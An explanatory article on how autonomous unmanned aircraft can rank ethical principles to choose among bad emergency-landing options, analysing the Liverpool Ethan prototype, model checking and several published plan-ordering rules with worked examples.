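# Ordered ethical principles for emergency decisions by unmanned aircraft

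## Why an aircraft without a pilot needs an order of priorities

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, so a person on the ground may control it remotely, or it may have to manage part of the flight by itself. Ordered ethical principles are one way to prepare a self-managing aircraft for emergencies. Its designers list the outcomes it should not cause, such as injury to people or damage to property, and rank them by severity, so that the onboard software can compare its options when all of them are bad. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool built a prototype in 2013, in a programming language they named Ethan.

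In one test case, the fuel subsystem warns that fuel is low, and the aircraft has to land with no safe site in reach. It can choose a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, or an empty public road. The road is also risky, because power or telephone lines run beside most highways and many rural roads, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook*. If the aircraft stays in the air, it will still have to choose when the tanks are empty, with fewer sites within gliding distance.

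The FAA defines a forced landing as an immediate landing, on or off an airport, by an aircraft that cannot continue its flight. Engine failure is the typical cause. A fuel shortage by itself calls for a precautionary landing, made while further flight is possible but unwise. Too many pilots delay a precautionary landing until it becomes a forced one. When choosing a site, the two differ mostly in the time available, so "forced landing" here covers any landing that an aircraft must make because it cannot safely continue.

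### What people expect of a pilot

Pilots normally follow the Rules of the Air, which govern matters such as right of way, minimum heights and signals, but they may break them in an emergency. In UK air navigation law, *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties* allows departures from the rules as far as necessary "for avoiding immediate danger", and requires the pilot to report them in writing within 10 days. The CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the British text of the common European rules, similarly allows departures that are absolutely necessary for safety. In the US, the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows a pilot to deviate from any rule in the relevant part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires.

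All three provisions replace a prohibition with a person's judgement. A pilot who is short of fuel may fly lower than the rules normally allow, but the exception does not determine whether to aim for the road or the field with the power lines. Training provides part of an order of priorities by placing people above the aircraft. The FAA warns that the desire to save the airplane leads pilots to stretch a glide or turn back to a runway they cannot reach, and advises that a pilot should sometimes sacrifice the aircraft so that its occupants can walk away.

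Some of what society expects of pilots is unwritten. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) point out that society assumes pilots do not intend to commit murder with the aircraft and will disregard the Rules of the Air to preserve human life. It has to assume this because nobody can determine in advance what a human being will do. Certification, the process by which a regulator accepts an aircraft as safe, relies on a similar assumption. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, safety arguments usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will try to keep the aircraft safe, and that assumption is rarely examined further.

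That assumption doesn't apply to an aircraft without a pilot. What the aircraft does when the fuel alert arrives follows from what its developers wrote or failed to write. Dennis and colleagues therefore add ethical requirements to the technical ones (the aircraft can fly at 10,000 feet) and the legal ones (a car must carry visible registration markings). Their example is that an aircraft flying itself may take a dangerous course only when no safe one is left. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't settle the low-fuel case, where every option is dangerous. It then permits all of them, so the developers still have to specify which danger is the least bad.

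A remote pilot only partly fills this gap. Under the eCFR's *In-flight emergency* provision, the operator of a small drone in the United States has the same emergency power to deviate, but can use it only while able to intervene. Drones are also flying farther from their operators. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

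### A decision-maker on top of an autopilot

To write such a requirement and check that an aircraft meets it, engineers need to know which part of the system makes the decision. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a layered structure that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the engines, sensors and control surfaces. The middle layer is continuous control, which in an aircraft means the autopilot. The top layer is a separate program, the agent, which makes the few high-level choices. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the agent has nothing more to do until the destination changes or something goes wrong.

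The split makes analysis possible. Speeds, positions and wind can take infinitely many values, and engineers study them with control mathematics, simulation and flight tests. The agent rarely needs the exact numbers. A fuel gauge gives a continuous reading, but the agent receives an alert about whether the level has fallen below a threshold. Its choices therefore depend on a limited set of yes-or-no facts, and a computer can work through the combinations.

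The Liverpool group writes its agents in the BDI style, which labels an agent's data as beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A plan connects these and has a trigger (usually a new goal or belief), a guard (conditions that must hold before the plan applies) and a body (the steps to carry out). In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, an agent that has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

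The reasons for an action are explicit in the program, so an investigator can find out why the agent took it, which is much harder with a neural network. The drawback is that in a typical BDI language the programmer supplies all the plans beforehand, and none of them may fit an emergency. Ethan addresses this by requesting new plans from a separate planner.

### Checking every case

Model checking can establish that a program of this sort always has a stated property. It checks the property on every possible run of the system, or of a model of it, whereas testing covers only selected inputs.

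A toy aircraft agent shows the difference. It has two beliefs, each true or false: that fuel is low, and that the field below is clear. Its first version has two plans. If fuel is not low, fly on; if fuel is low, land in the field. The property to check is that the agent never chooses to land in the field unless it believes the field to be clear. In the notation that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use, this comes out as

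□(A land_in_field → B field_clear)

where □ means "always", A means that the agent takes the action and B that it holds the belief. Two beliefs give four cases.

| Fuel low? | Field clear? | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fly on | Fly on |
| No | Yes | Fly on | Fly on |
| Yes | Yes | Land in field | Land in field |
| Yes | No | Land in field (property fails) | Request other sites |

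A tester who tried only the first three rows would pass the faulty program. The model checker also tries the fourth, finds the violation and returns that run as a counterexample. The programmer then adds "field clear" to the guard of the landing plan, writes another plan for the remaining case, and runs the check again.

Real agents act over time, and their beliefs can change at every step. Two yes-or-no beliefs, read three times in a row, allow 4³ = 64 different histories. The toy agent stores only its current beliefs, so all 64 histories pass through the same four states, and the checker needs to examine each state only once. An agent that also stores its goals and the plans it has tried has many more possible states. The Liverpool tool, AJPF, extends a model checker for Java programs and checks the agent program directly, so nobody has to build a simplified model of the agent. Wherever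 sensor information might or might not arrive, AJPF checks both cases.

In the 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that high-level rules stay fairly readable as they multiply, but the methods of proof do not scale as well, so his group tries to keep the agent as small as it can.

The property itself is also limited because it concerns what the agent believes. If a hedge hides a walker, the corrected toy agent will land in an occupied field and the proof will still hold. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit deliberately. They argue that no model of the real world is exact, and that it is useful to know for certain that an agent never *knowingly* picks the unsafe option, much as people judge a human by whether they made the safest decision they could with the information they had.

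### Reasoning about harm, or only avoiding it

So far, the toy agent avoids occupied fields because a programmer put a condition into a guard, not because it reasons about ethics. If no field is clear, it has no information for comparing a field of people with a field of cows.

The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical impact agent only has effects that matter ethically, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Moor's examples are the devices that warn pilots that they may hit the ground or another aircraft. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about different situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also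 has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The Ethan aircraft falls into two of these classes. In ordinary flight its ethics are implicit, because it follows plans that its developers have already checked against the Rules of the Air. When no such plan remains, its ethics become explicit, because it compares new plans by the principles each would violate. They are only modestly explicit, since people fixed the principles and their order beforehand and the agent applies them. Moor noted that one machine can belong to more than one class and that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

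The argument for taking the second step is that designers cannot foresee every choice a machine will face. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that machines now work in such changeable settings that nobody can settle the ethics of every possible course of action at design time, so some of the reasoning has to happen while the machine runs. They add that such a machine is still not a full moral agent, and that whoever develops or deploys it remains responsible for making sure it reasons well.

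### From a veto to an order

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits the first working system of explicit ethical reasoning to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposed use of lethal force. It gathers evidence about the situation in logical form and tests the proposal against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any proposal that violates a prohibition or fails to meet an obligation. If the proposal passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

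A veto works well where doing nothing is acceptable, as when a weapon can be kept from firing. An aircraft without fuel will come down whether or not a governor permits the site, so a governor that rejected all three sites in the low-fuel case would leave the outcome to chance.

In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012), Thomas Dubot of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA reviewed the Rules of the Air and international performance targets for air traffic management to find out what behaviour other airspace users would expect. By one estimate Dubot cites, 30% of existing regulation applied to unmanned aircraft as it stood, 54% might apply or need revision, and 16% did not apply. Unmanned aircraft also introduced a possibility that Dubot called "sacrificability", a deliberate, controlled crash to reduce the risk to people and property.

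The result was eight rules, several of which give way to earlier ones, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first protects human beings, the second requires contact with and obedience to authorised personnel, and the third protects the aircraft and all other human property. Dubot held that safety is never open to trade-offs but found it difficult to set clear priorities among the rest, given the variety of aircraft and missions. This matters in a forced landing because the third rule gives the aircraft and other people's property equal weight, and so offers no way to choose between wrecking the aircraft and bringing down a power line. Dubot planned to formalise the rules in logic but had not yet done so.

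In earlier work, the Liverpool group had model-checked an aircraft agent against a small set of the Rules of the Air, including the rule that an aircraft meeting another head-on turns right. The 2013 paper addressed what the agent should do when obeying such a rule does not help. Dennis and colleagues moved Arkin's governor inside the agent, where it acts before the agent has chosen a plan, and made it compare plans instead of forbidding them. Principles became soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better plan. An ethical policy, which consists of the principles in order of seriousness, determines which plans are better. They tried this on three emergencies worked out with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot: failed brakes on a runway, an intruding aircraft that will not give way, and the fuel shortage.

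The same four researchers published a journal article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, in 2016. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher described it as a study of decisions in exceptional circumstances, in which the agent weighs the ethical risks of plans from an underlying planning system. Their textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, devotes a chapter to Ethan, directly after one on the certification of unmanned aircraft, and their 2024 paper uses the emergency landing again as a worked example. Others have since applied different formalisms to unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* (2026), which cites the Ethan work as a precedent, also reports a method by Ghosh and Smith that classes actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, with an autonomous unmanned aircraft as its case study.

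## Principles and the order placed on them

In their 2024 restatement, Dennis and Fisher give exact definitions of the two parts of an ethical policy, the principles and their order. They write a principle as Eφ, where φ is a statement that is either true or false in a given situation, such as "nobody comes to harm". Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or allow it to become false. An agent therefore violates the example principle whether it steers an aircraft into a crowd or does nothing while the aircraft drifts into one.

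Dennis and colleagues chose in 2013 to consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so an Ethan principle against speeding would treat one second of speeding the same as ten minutes. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) made the opposite choice for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each of their rules gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance. One version of their speed-limit rule measures how long the car stays above 45 km/h, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as it can.

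The policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order over them. "Total" means that for any two principles, either one is graver to violate than the other or the two are equally grave. In the 2013 policy for an intruding aircraft, for example, the rule to turn right and the 500-foot low-flying rule are tied at rank 2. No principle in that policy has rank 1, but this makes no difference to the agent, because only the order of the ranks matters.

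Every policy also contains one vacuous principle, Eφ₀, which every plan satisfies. Dennis and Fisher place it strictly below all the others in gravity, so it works like a rank of 0 and makes violating any real principle worse than violating none.

### Which way the numbers run

The 2013 text gives higher numbers to graver violations, but the 2024 restatement writes the same order with ">", which there means "less unethical to violate", so property comes first and people last. Anyone who reads ">" as "more important than" will get the order backwards.

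A sample program in the 2013 paper also contradicts the paper's text. For an aircraft whose brakes have failed, the text ranks damage to the aircraft 1 (least grave) and collision with a manned aircraft 4, while the program ranks them 4 and 1. An agent that applied the text's rule to the program's numbers would continue straight into the manned aircraft, but in the published result it turns left, off the runway.

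### The four formal principles

Dennis and colleagues assumed that the aircraft flies only in civilian settings and proposed four principles as examples to show the method at work.

| Formal principle | Symbol in the sources | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people | f₁ | 4 |
| Do not harm animals | f₂ | 3 |
| Do not damage the aircraft itself | f₃ | 2 |
| Do not damage property | f₄ | 1 |

These are formal principles, a term from moral philosophy for principles stated without reference to a situation. They apply almost anywhere, but an agent cannot act on them directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left is harmless for an aircraft in clear air, but on the ground the same move can take it off the tarmac and into a member of staff. "Do not harm people" applies in both cases, but a program that stores only those words cannot distinguish the harmless move from the dangerous one.

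Someone therefore has to translate each formal principle into substantive principles, which name concrete outcomes to avoid in a particular context. In the prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing. The designers know all the phases beforehand, and the aircraft is in only one at a time. A substantive principle is written E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is an observable outcome that would violate a formal principle in that context, and i is the rank. (φ is the bad outcome here, whereas in the 2024 notation it is the good one.) For the aircraft with failed brakes, "do not harm people" becomes "do not collide with people", at rank 3.

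The same formal principle can produce several substantive ones. A collision with a manned aircraft also harms people, but it has a separate entry at rank 4. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher cited this split as a sign that nobody has a good account of what should count as a single principle, or of whether principles should form a hierarchy, with safety at the top and entries below it for whose safety is at stake. Other entries don't clearly come from any formal principle. For example, the policy for the intruding aircraft includes the rule to turn right, although none of the four formal principles mentions the Rules of the Air.

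The prototype stores only the finished substantive list. Because its designers knew every context, they left out the links to the formal principles. The program does not record that runway lights are property, so it cannot check whether a substantive policy agrees with the formal order.

### Prohibitions, preconditions and duties after a breach

A hard prohibition, such as the veto of Arkin's governor, often gives the same result as an order of principles. If "do not harm people" ranks highest, the agent never chooses a plan that violates it when another plan does not. If every plan violates it, the order still selects one, whereas a prohibition rules them all out. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues likewise have no concept of infeasibility, so the car has to choose the least catastrophic outcome even if all are catastrophic.

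A designer can also reserve prohibitions for a few cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh, but also includes some "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do. Anthropic argues that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

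Matteo Turilli, in *Ethical protocols design* (2007), gives a general argument for treating machines more strictly than people. People can ignore an ethical principle and face the consequences. A machine's designer turns the principle into a precondition, without which the machine cannot perform the operation. Turilli does this by specifying the set of parts of a system that must take part in an operation. The set for selling a copyrighted work contains only the copyright holder. The set for killing is empty, so the precondition for every killing operation is always false.

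Dennis and colleagues connect this view to punishment, arguing that a machine does not respond to threats and so must be constrained before it acts. They kept constraints that apply before action but dropped the always-false precondition, which could stop an aircraft from beginning any landing if there were people at every site within reach. The Ethan agent therefore has some of the latitude that Turilli leaves to people, but not their freedom to disregard the principles.

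An ordered policy also resembles a set of contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines these as obligations about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true, such as "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise". The UK requirement to report a departure from the Rules of the Air has the same form.

These obligations are hard to express in logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the example in four sentences:

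1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentences 1 and 2 together imply that Jones ought to tell them, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The sentences seem consistent in English, but standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, does not allow obligations to conflict in this way, so the set is contradictory in that logic.

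The Ethan policy avoids the problem because, as Dennis and colleagues stress, all of its principles are in force at the same time. Suppose a designer wrote instead, "Do not land among people; if you must, avoid damaging property." The second clause would apply only to sites with people, and the agent would have no reason to prefer an empty field to an empty greenhouse. In an ordered policy, damage to the greenhouse counts whether or not anyone is in danger. However, the 2013 policies contain no duties that arise from a violation, such as reporting it afterwards.

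### The aircraft or the house

The formal order ranks damage to the aircraft as graver than damage to property, but the policies for concrete situations rank it as less grave. With failed brakes, damage to the aircraft has rank 1 and a collision with airport hardware, such as runway lights, has rank 2. With low fuel, damage to the aircraft again has rank 1, objects on the ground have rank 3, and critical infrastructure has rank 4.

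Dennis and colleagues call a substantive policy a "context-dependent refinement" of the formal one. They do not define refinement, but Censi and colleagues give a definition that can be used as a test. A refined rulebook may add priorities that the original left open, but it must keep every strict preference between outcomes that the original implied. Their example is a car with an obstacle ahead. In the basic rulebook, getting stuck is worse than leaving the lane or passing too close to the obstacle, but those two are not ranked against each other. A developer may rank them either way, and getting stuck remains the worst outcome.

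The aircraft policies fail this test. If one plan damages only the aircraft and another damages only a runway light, the formal order ranks the second as better but the failed-brakes policy ranks the first as better. The policy therefore reverses a preference in the formal order instead of filling a gap.

The low-fuel policy also fails because it inserts the 500-foot rule at rank 2, above damage to the aircraft. Censi and colleagues show that adding a new rule is safe in general only at the bottom of the order. Under the four formal principles, a plan that breaks only the 500-foot rule is better than one that damages only the aircraft, because the first plan violates none of the principles. The low-fuel policy reverses this ranking. This doesn't change the published choice of landing site, because all three sites involve breaking the 500-foot rule.

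The order could be defended as consistent on the grounds that airport hardware and power lines are more than property. A broken runway light may endanger the next aircraft to land, and a severed line may cut off a hospital, so their ranks could derive partly from "do not harm people". But the 2024 restatement doesn't support this reading for the landing case, because it classes damage to critical infrastructure as a violation of the property principle. Its description of the power-line field also omits damage to the aircraft, so none of its four landing options involves a trade-off between the aircraft and property.

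Another defence is to treat the formal order as a default that designers may override in any context. That describes what happened, but it makes the formal order much weaker, because someone who approved the four principles in their stated order could not tell from that order how the aircraft would treat a house.

Suppose an aircraft has lost its engine and can reach either a pond, where it would sink, or the garden of a house it classifies as empty, where it would demolish a conservatory but survive. Under the formal order, it lands in the garden, so the operator keeps the aircraft and a stranger loses part of a home. If the order ranked the aircraft below property, it would land in the pond.

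Engineers who work on forced landings mostly put protecting people above saving the aircraft. *Integration of Terrain Image Sensing with UAV Safety Management Protocols*, by Patterson, McClean and colleagues, lists four aims for a safe landing system: minimise expected human casualties, minimise damage to external property, and maximise the chances that the aircraft and then its payload survive. It adds that a lake may be a safer place to land than a school yard. *Landing site selection during UAS forced landings using decision making Bayesian networks*, by Coombes, Chen and Render, states outright that human life and property matter more than the airframe and payload. Both papers draw on the same 2004 NASA report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

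Coombes and colleagues put the priority into numbers. In their scoring, a site within easy reach and far from civilians gets 0.625 for suitability even if the aircraft would crash there, while an equally reachable site close to civilians gets 0.5625 even if the aircraft would land safely. But the priority is a weighting, not a strict order. If the aircraft can only just reach the remote site, the score for crashing there falls to 0.4375, and the safe landing near civilians scores higher.

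The reason for protecting an aircraft also changes when nobody is inside. Mejias, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009), in *Forced Landing Technologies for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, note that a pilot choosing a field wants to land near populated areas so that medical help can arrive quickly. An unmanned aircraft has no occupants to rescue and should avoid people entirely. Damage to it is therefore mainly a loss to its owner, which makes it a kind of property damage.

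Still, simply swapping the two formal principles would be a mistake. "Property" covers a fence post as well as a house, and few people would want an expensive aircraft to destroy itself to save a fence post. Since principles have no degrees, one rank for all property is bound to be wrong in some cases. The 2024 definition already allows a better arrangement, in which the formal order ranks the aircraft and property equally, much as Dubot's third rule does. Each context could then place houses and power lines above the aircraft and fence posts below it, without reversing any priority in the formal order.

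## From ranked principles to ranked plans

An ethical policy ranks individual principles, but an aircraft has to choose between whole plans, and a plan can violate several principles at once. In the low-fuel emergency, landing in the field with power lines violates four principles, while landing in the field with people violates two. Counting violations therefore favors the field with people, but ranking them by seriousness makes it the worst of the three sites, because the policy treats colliding with people as the most serious violation.

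Dennis and colleagues wanted the agent to favour plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity". Their rule for comparing two plans, the plan order, puts gravity first and uses number only to separate plans that violate principles of the same rank.

### The plan order

Two plans are compared one rank at a time, starting at the highest rank in the policy. If one plan violates fewer principles of that rank, it is more ethical and the comparison ends. If both violate the same number, the comparison moves down one rank. Two plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical.

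In symbols, let nᵣ(p) be the number of principles of rank r that plan p violates, and let i be the highest rank at which the counts for p₁ and p₂ differ. Then

p₁ ≻ p₂ exactly when nᵢ(p₁) < nᵢ(p₂)

where ≻ means "is more ethical than". If the counts differ at no rank, p₁ ∼ p₂, meaning that the plans are equally ethical. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words the same way: the first letter that differs decides, whatever comes after it.

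Both clauses of the definition printed in 2013 need some repair before they give this rule. Suppose plans p₁ and p₂ violate the sets of principles S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first clause should make p₁ more ethical than p₂ if S₂ contains a principle that outranks every principle in S₁. The printed version has S₂ in both places, apparently by mistake, so it requires some principle in S₂ to outrank every principle in S₂, including itself, which is impossible.

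The misprint is harmless because the second clause covers the same cases. Under that clause, p₁ is more ethical if S₁ has fewer principles than S₂ at some rank i and the plans match at the ranks above. A plan whose gravest violation has rank 2 is therefore more ethical than one whose gravest has rank 4, since the first has no violations at rank 4 and the second has at least one.

The second clause defines a match in a way that can produce a contradiction. For each principle in S₁ ranked above i, there must be "exactly one" of the same rank in S₂. Suppose one plan violates two principles of rank 4, written {4, 4}, and a second violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 3, written {4, 3}. The second plan is more ethical because it has fewer violations at rank 4. But the first has fewer at rank 3, and each of its rank-4 principles matches exactly one rank-4 principle in the second plan, the same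 one both times. Read literally, the clause therefore makes each plan more ethical than the other. The contradiction disappears if each principle in S₁ must pair with a different one in S₂, and the clause then agrees with the counting rule above.

Dennis and colleagues note that Sardiña and Shapiro had already selected plans in much the same way in 2003, for agents with ranked goals. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) states the idea more cleanly, for robots. It sorts a robot's values into levels of priority, counts how many values each plan satisfies at each level, and compares the counts from the top level down. Since each level holds a fixed number of values, satisfying more of them is the same as violating fewer, so this is the 2013 rule stated in terms of values satisfied instead of violated. The paper also shows why the levels are needed. If a robot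 must either kill a human or leave a door open, each choice violates one value, so a count without levels treats the two as equally good.

### Three emergencies

The table applies the plan order to the three emergencies from 2013. The labels list the principles each plan risks violating. They come from a planner and are taken as given here.

| Emergency | Plan | What it risks | Ranks violated | Place |
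|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Runway lights, own aircraft | {2, 1} | 1 |
| | Turn right | A person, own aircraft | {3, 1} | 2 |
| | Straight on | A manned aircraft | {4} | 3 |
| Intruder | Turn left | Breaking the turn-right rule | {2} | 1 |
| | Return to base | Another aircraft | {4} | 2 |
| | Emergency landing | Another aircraft, objects on the ground, breaking the 500-foot rule | {4, 3, 2} | 3 |
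| Low fuel | Empty road | Critical infrastructure, breaking the 500-foot rule | {4, 2} | 1 |
| | Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, breaking the 500-foot rule, own aircraft | {4, 3, 2, 1} | 2 |
| | Field with people | People, breaking the 500-foot rule | {5, 2} | 3 |

In the first case, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights along both edges, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Going straight on violates only one principle, but it is the gravest in the policy, so that plan comes last. Of the two turns, only the right has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft turns left. The label for the right turn seems incomplete, because that route also crosses a row of lights. Adding the lights makes it {3, 2, 1}. The right turn then violates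 every principle that the left turn does and also endangers a person, so it would be worse than the left turn however the principles were ranked.

In the intruder case, the agent has to choose a new plan twice. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. The intruder keeps coming, so the agent asks for other plans and chooses to turn left, which violates only the turn-right rule. The intruder matches that turn too. The agent does not retry failed plans, so its remaining options are to return to base or make an emergency landing. Both have one violation at rank 4, but only the landing has one at rank 3, so the aircraft returns to base and escapes the intruder.

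In the low-fuel case, the field with people is eliminated at rank 5 because it has the only violation there. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4 with one violation each. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, which Dennis and colleagues give as the reason for choosing the road.

In that last step, the order of the principles matters only for the choice between the road and the field with people. Landing in the field with power lines endangers everything that landing on the road does, so the road is the better of those two under any ordering. But if critical infrastructure had rank 5 and people rank 4, the aircraft would land in the field with people.

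The same is true of the second round with the intruder, where the emergency landing commits the same single violation as the return to base, plus two more. No published plan violates two principles of equal rank either, so every count in the three cases is zero or one. The examples illustrate the plan order without testing the parts that are easiest to get wrong.

### When the formal principles leave a tie

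In 2024, Dennis and Fisher instead labelled the landing sites with the four formal principles and added an empty field that violates none of them. That field ranks first when it is available. The road and the field with power lines each violate only "do not damage property", so both plans are {1}, while the field with people is {4}. Without the empty field, the plan order leaves the road and the field with power lines tied.

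The tie arises because one broad principle covers two kinds of damage. The 2024 description of the power-line site mentions both critical infrastructure and objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft. Both count as property, and since a principle can't be violated to a greater or lesser degree, the second kind of damage doesn't make the violation worse. The 2013 policy ranks the two kinds separately, and its label for the site also includes damage to the aircraft. Either difference is enough to put the road ahead. If both were absent, the two sites would tie in the 2013 policy too.

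In this case, the concrete principles settle what the formal ones leave open, so whoever writes them has a good deal of influence. Splitting one principle into two can break a tie. If both new principles keep the original rank, a plan that violates both now has two violations instead of one. The number of victims does not affect the count. A plan to land in a field with one person and a plan to land in a field with fifty each violate "do not collide with people" once.

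### Later wordings of the rule

The Liverpool researchers have described their plan order in different ways since 2013. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides from 2021, gives three conditions, any of which makes one plan worse than another:

1. It violates a principle and the other plan violates none.
2. Leaving out the principles that both plans violate, its worst violation is graver than the other plan's worst.
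3. Those worst violations are equally grave, but it violates more principles.

The third condition departs from the 2013 rule, under which plans that tie at one rank are compared at the next rank down. Under the 2021 wording, all violations are counted together, whatever their rank. Dennis (2023) used the same three conditions in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*.

The two wordings give the same result if no two principles share a rank. Once the shared violations are set aside, the worst violations left in each plan cannot have equal ranks, so the third condition matters only when one plan has no violations left, and that plan is then better under both rules. Each principle in the brake-failure and low-fuel policies has its own rank. The intruder policy has two principles at rank 2 but none below them, so a tie at rank 2 leaves no lesser violations to count. The two wordings therefore agree on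 every pair of plans under all three published policies.

They come apart when principles share a rank and there are others beneath them. Suppose a designer splits critical infrastructure into power lines and railways, both at rank 4, and puts the aircraft and its cargo at rank 1. The aircraft can reach two sites:

- a car park, which risks a power line and parked cars: {4, 3}
- an embankment, which risks a railway, the aircraft and its cargo: {4, 1, 1}

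Under the 2013 rule, the sites tie at rank 4, but the car park has a violation at rank 3 and the embankment has none, so the aircraft lands on the embankment. Under the 2021 wording, the worst violations that the sites do not share are the power line and the railway, which are equally serious. The car park has two violations and the embankment has three, so the aircraft lands in the car park.

Now suppose the embankment carries a power line instead of a railway. Both sites then violate the same rank-4 principle, so the 2021 wording excludes it from the comparison. The worst remaining violation is rank 3 for the car park and rank 1 for the embankment, so the aircraft lands on the embankment. Replacing one rank-4 risk with another has reversed the choice, although the policy treats the two as equally bad.

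Dennis and Slavkovik's August 2018 survey, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, gives a shorter description. The agent prefers plans that violate lower-priority principles and, when two plans violate principles of the same priority, the plan with fewer violations. This version counts violations that both plans share. If "the same priority" refers to each plan's gravest violation, the aircraft lands in the car park in both versions of the example.

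Grandi and colleagues' second rule compares which values the plans satisfy, instead of how many. At each level, one plan is better only if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other does not, the rule gives no answer. The table shows which of the two plans each rule ranks as more ethical.

| Rule | Same rank-4 principle | Different rank-4 principles |
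|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, 2013 | {4, 1, 1} | {4, 1, 1} |
| Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018 | {4, 3} | {4, 3} |
| Dennis, 2021 and 2023 | {4, 1, 1} | {4, 3} |
| Grandi and colleagues, by counting | {4, 1, 1} | {4, 1, 1} |
| Grandi and colleagues, by sets | {4, 1, 1} | No answer |

A slide has little room, and Dennis may have meant only to summarise the 2013 rule. As a rule in its own right, though, the 2021 wording has a serious defect, because it can go round in a circle. Add crops to the principles at rank 1, and give the aircraft a third site, an orchard, which risks a power line, the aircraft, its cargo and the crops: {4, 1, 1, 1}. The embankment has its railway again. The three comparisons come out as follows:

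- The orchard beats the car park. They share the power line, and what remains is rank 1 against rank 3.
- The car park beats the embankment, because the power line and the railway are equally grave and two violations are fewer than three.
- The embankment beats the orchard. Leaving out the aircraft and cargo, the worst risks are again the railway and the power line, and three violations are fewer than four.

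Every site loses to one of the others, so there is no least unethical plan, and the agent's choice would depend on the order in which it compared them. The 2013 rule cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each plan the same list of counts whatever the plan is compared with. It ranks the embankment first, then the orchard, then the car park. For a program meant to pick the least unethical plan, avoiding cycles is a strong reason to keep the 2013 rule wherever principles may share a rank.

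### Adding up weighted violations

A more familiar way to combine considerations is to weight each one and add them up. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab did this with small robots, as Dennis and Fisher recount in their 2018 survey. The robot simulates each possible action and scores the result on measures such as how close a human comes to danger, how close the robot itself does, and how near it gets to its goal. It then adds up the weighted scores and takes the action with the highest total.

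The low-fuel case shows how this differs from the plan order. Suppose each principle's rank also serves as its weight, and the agent picks the lowest total:

- empty road: 4 + 2 = 6
- field with people: 5 + 2 = 7
- field with power lines: 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10

The road is again the selected option. If traffic fills the road and the planner no longer offers it, the weighted sum selects the field with people, which scores 7 against 10 for the power lines. The plan order selects the power lines, because a violation at rank 5 is worse than any collection of violations below it. In the weighted sum, the combined risks to infrastructure, objects on the ground and the aircraft itself outweigh the risk to people.

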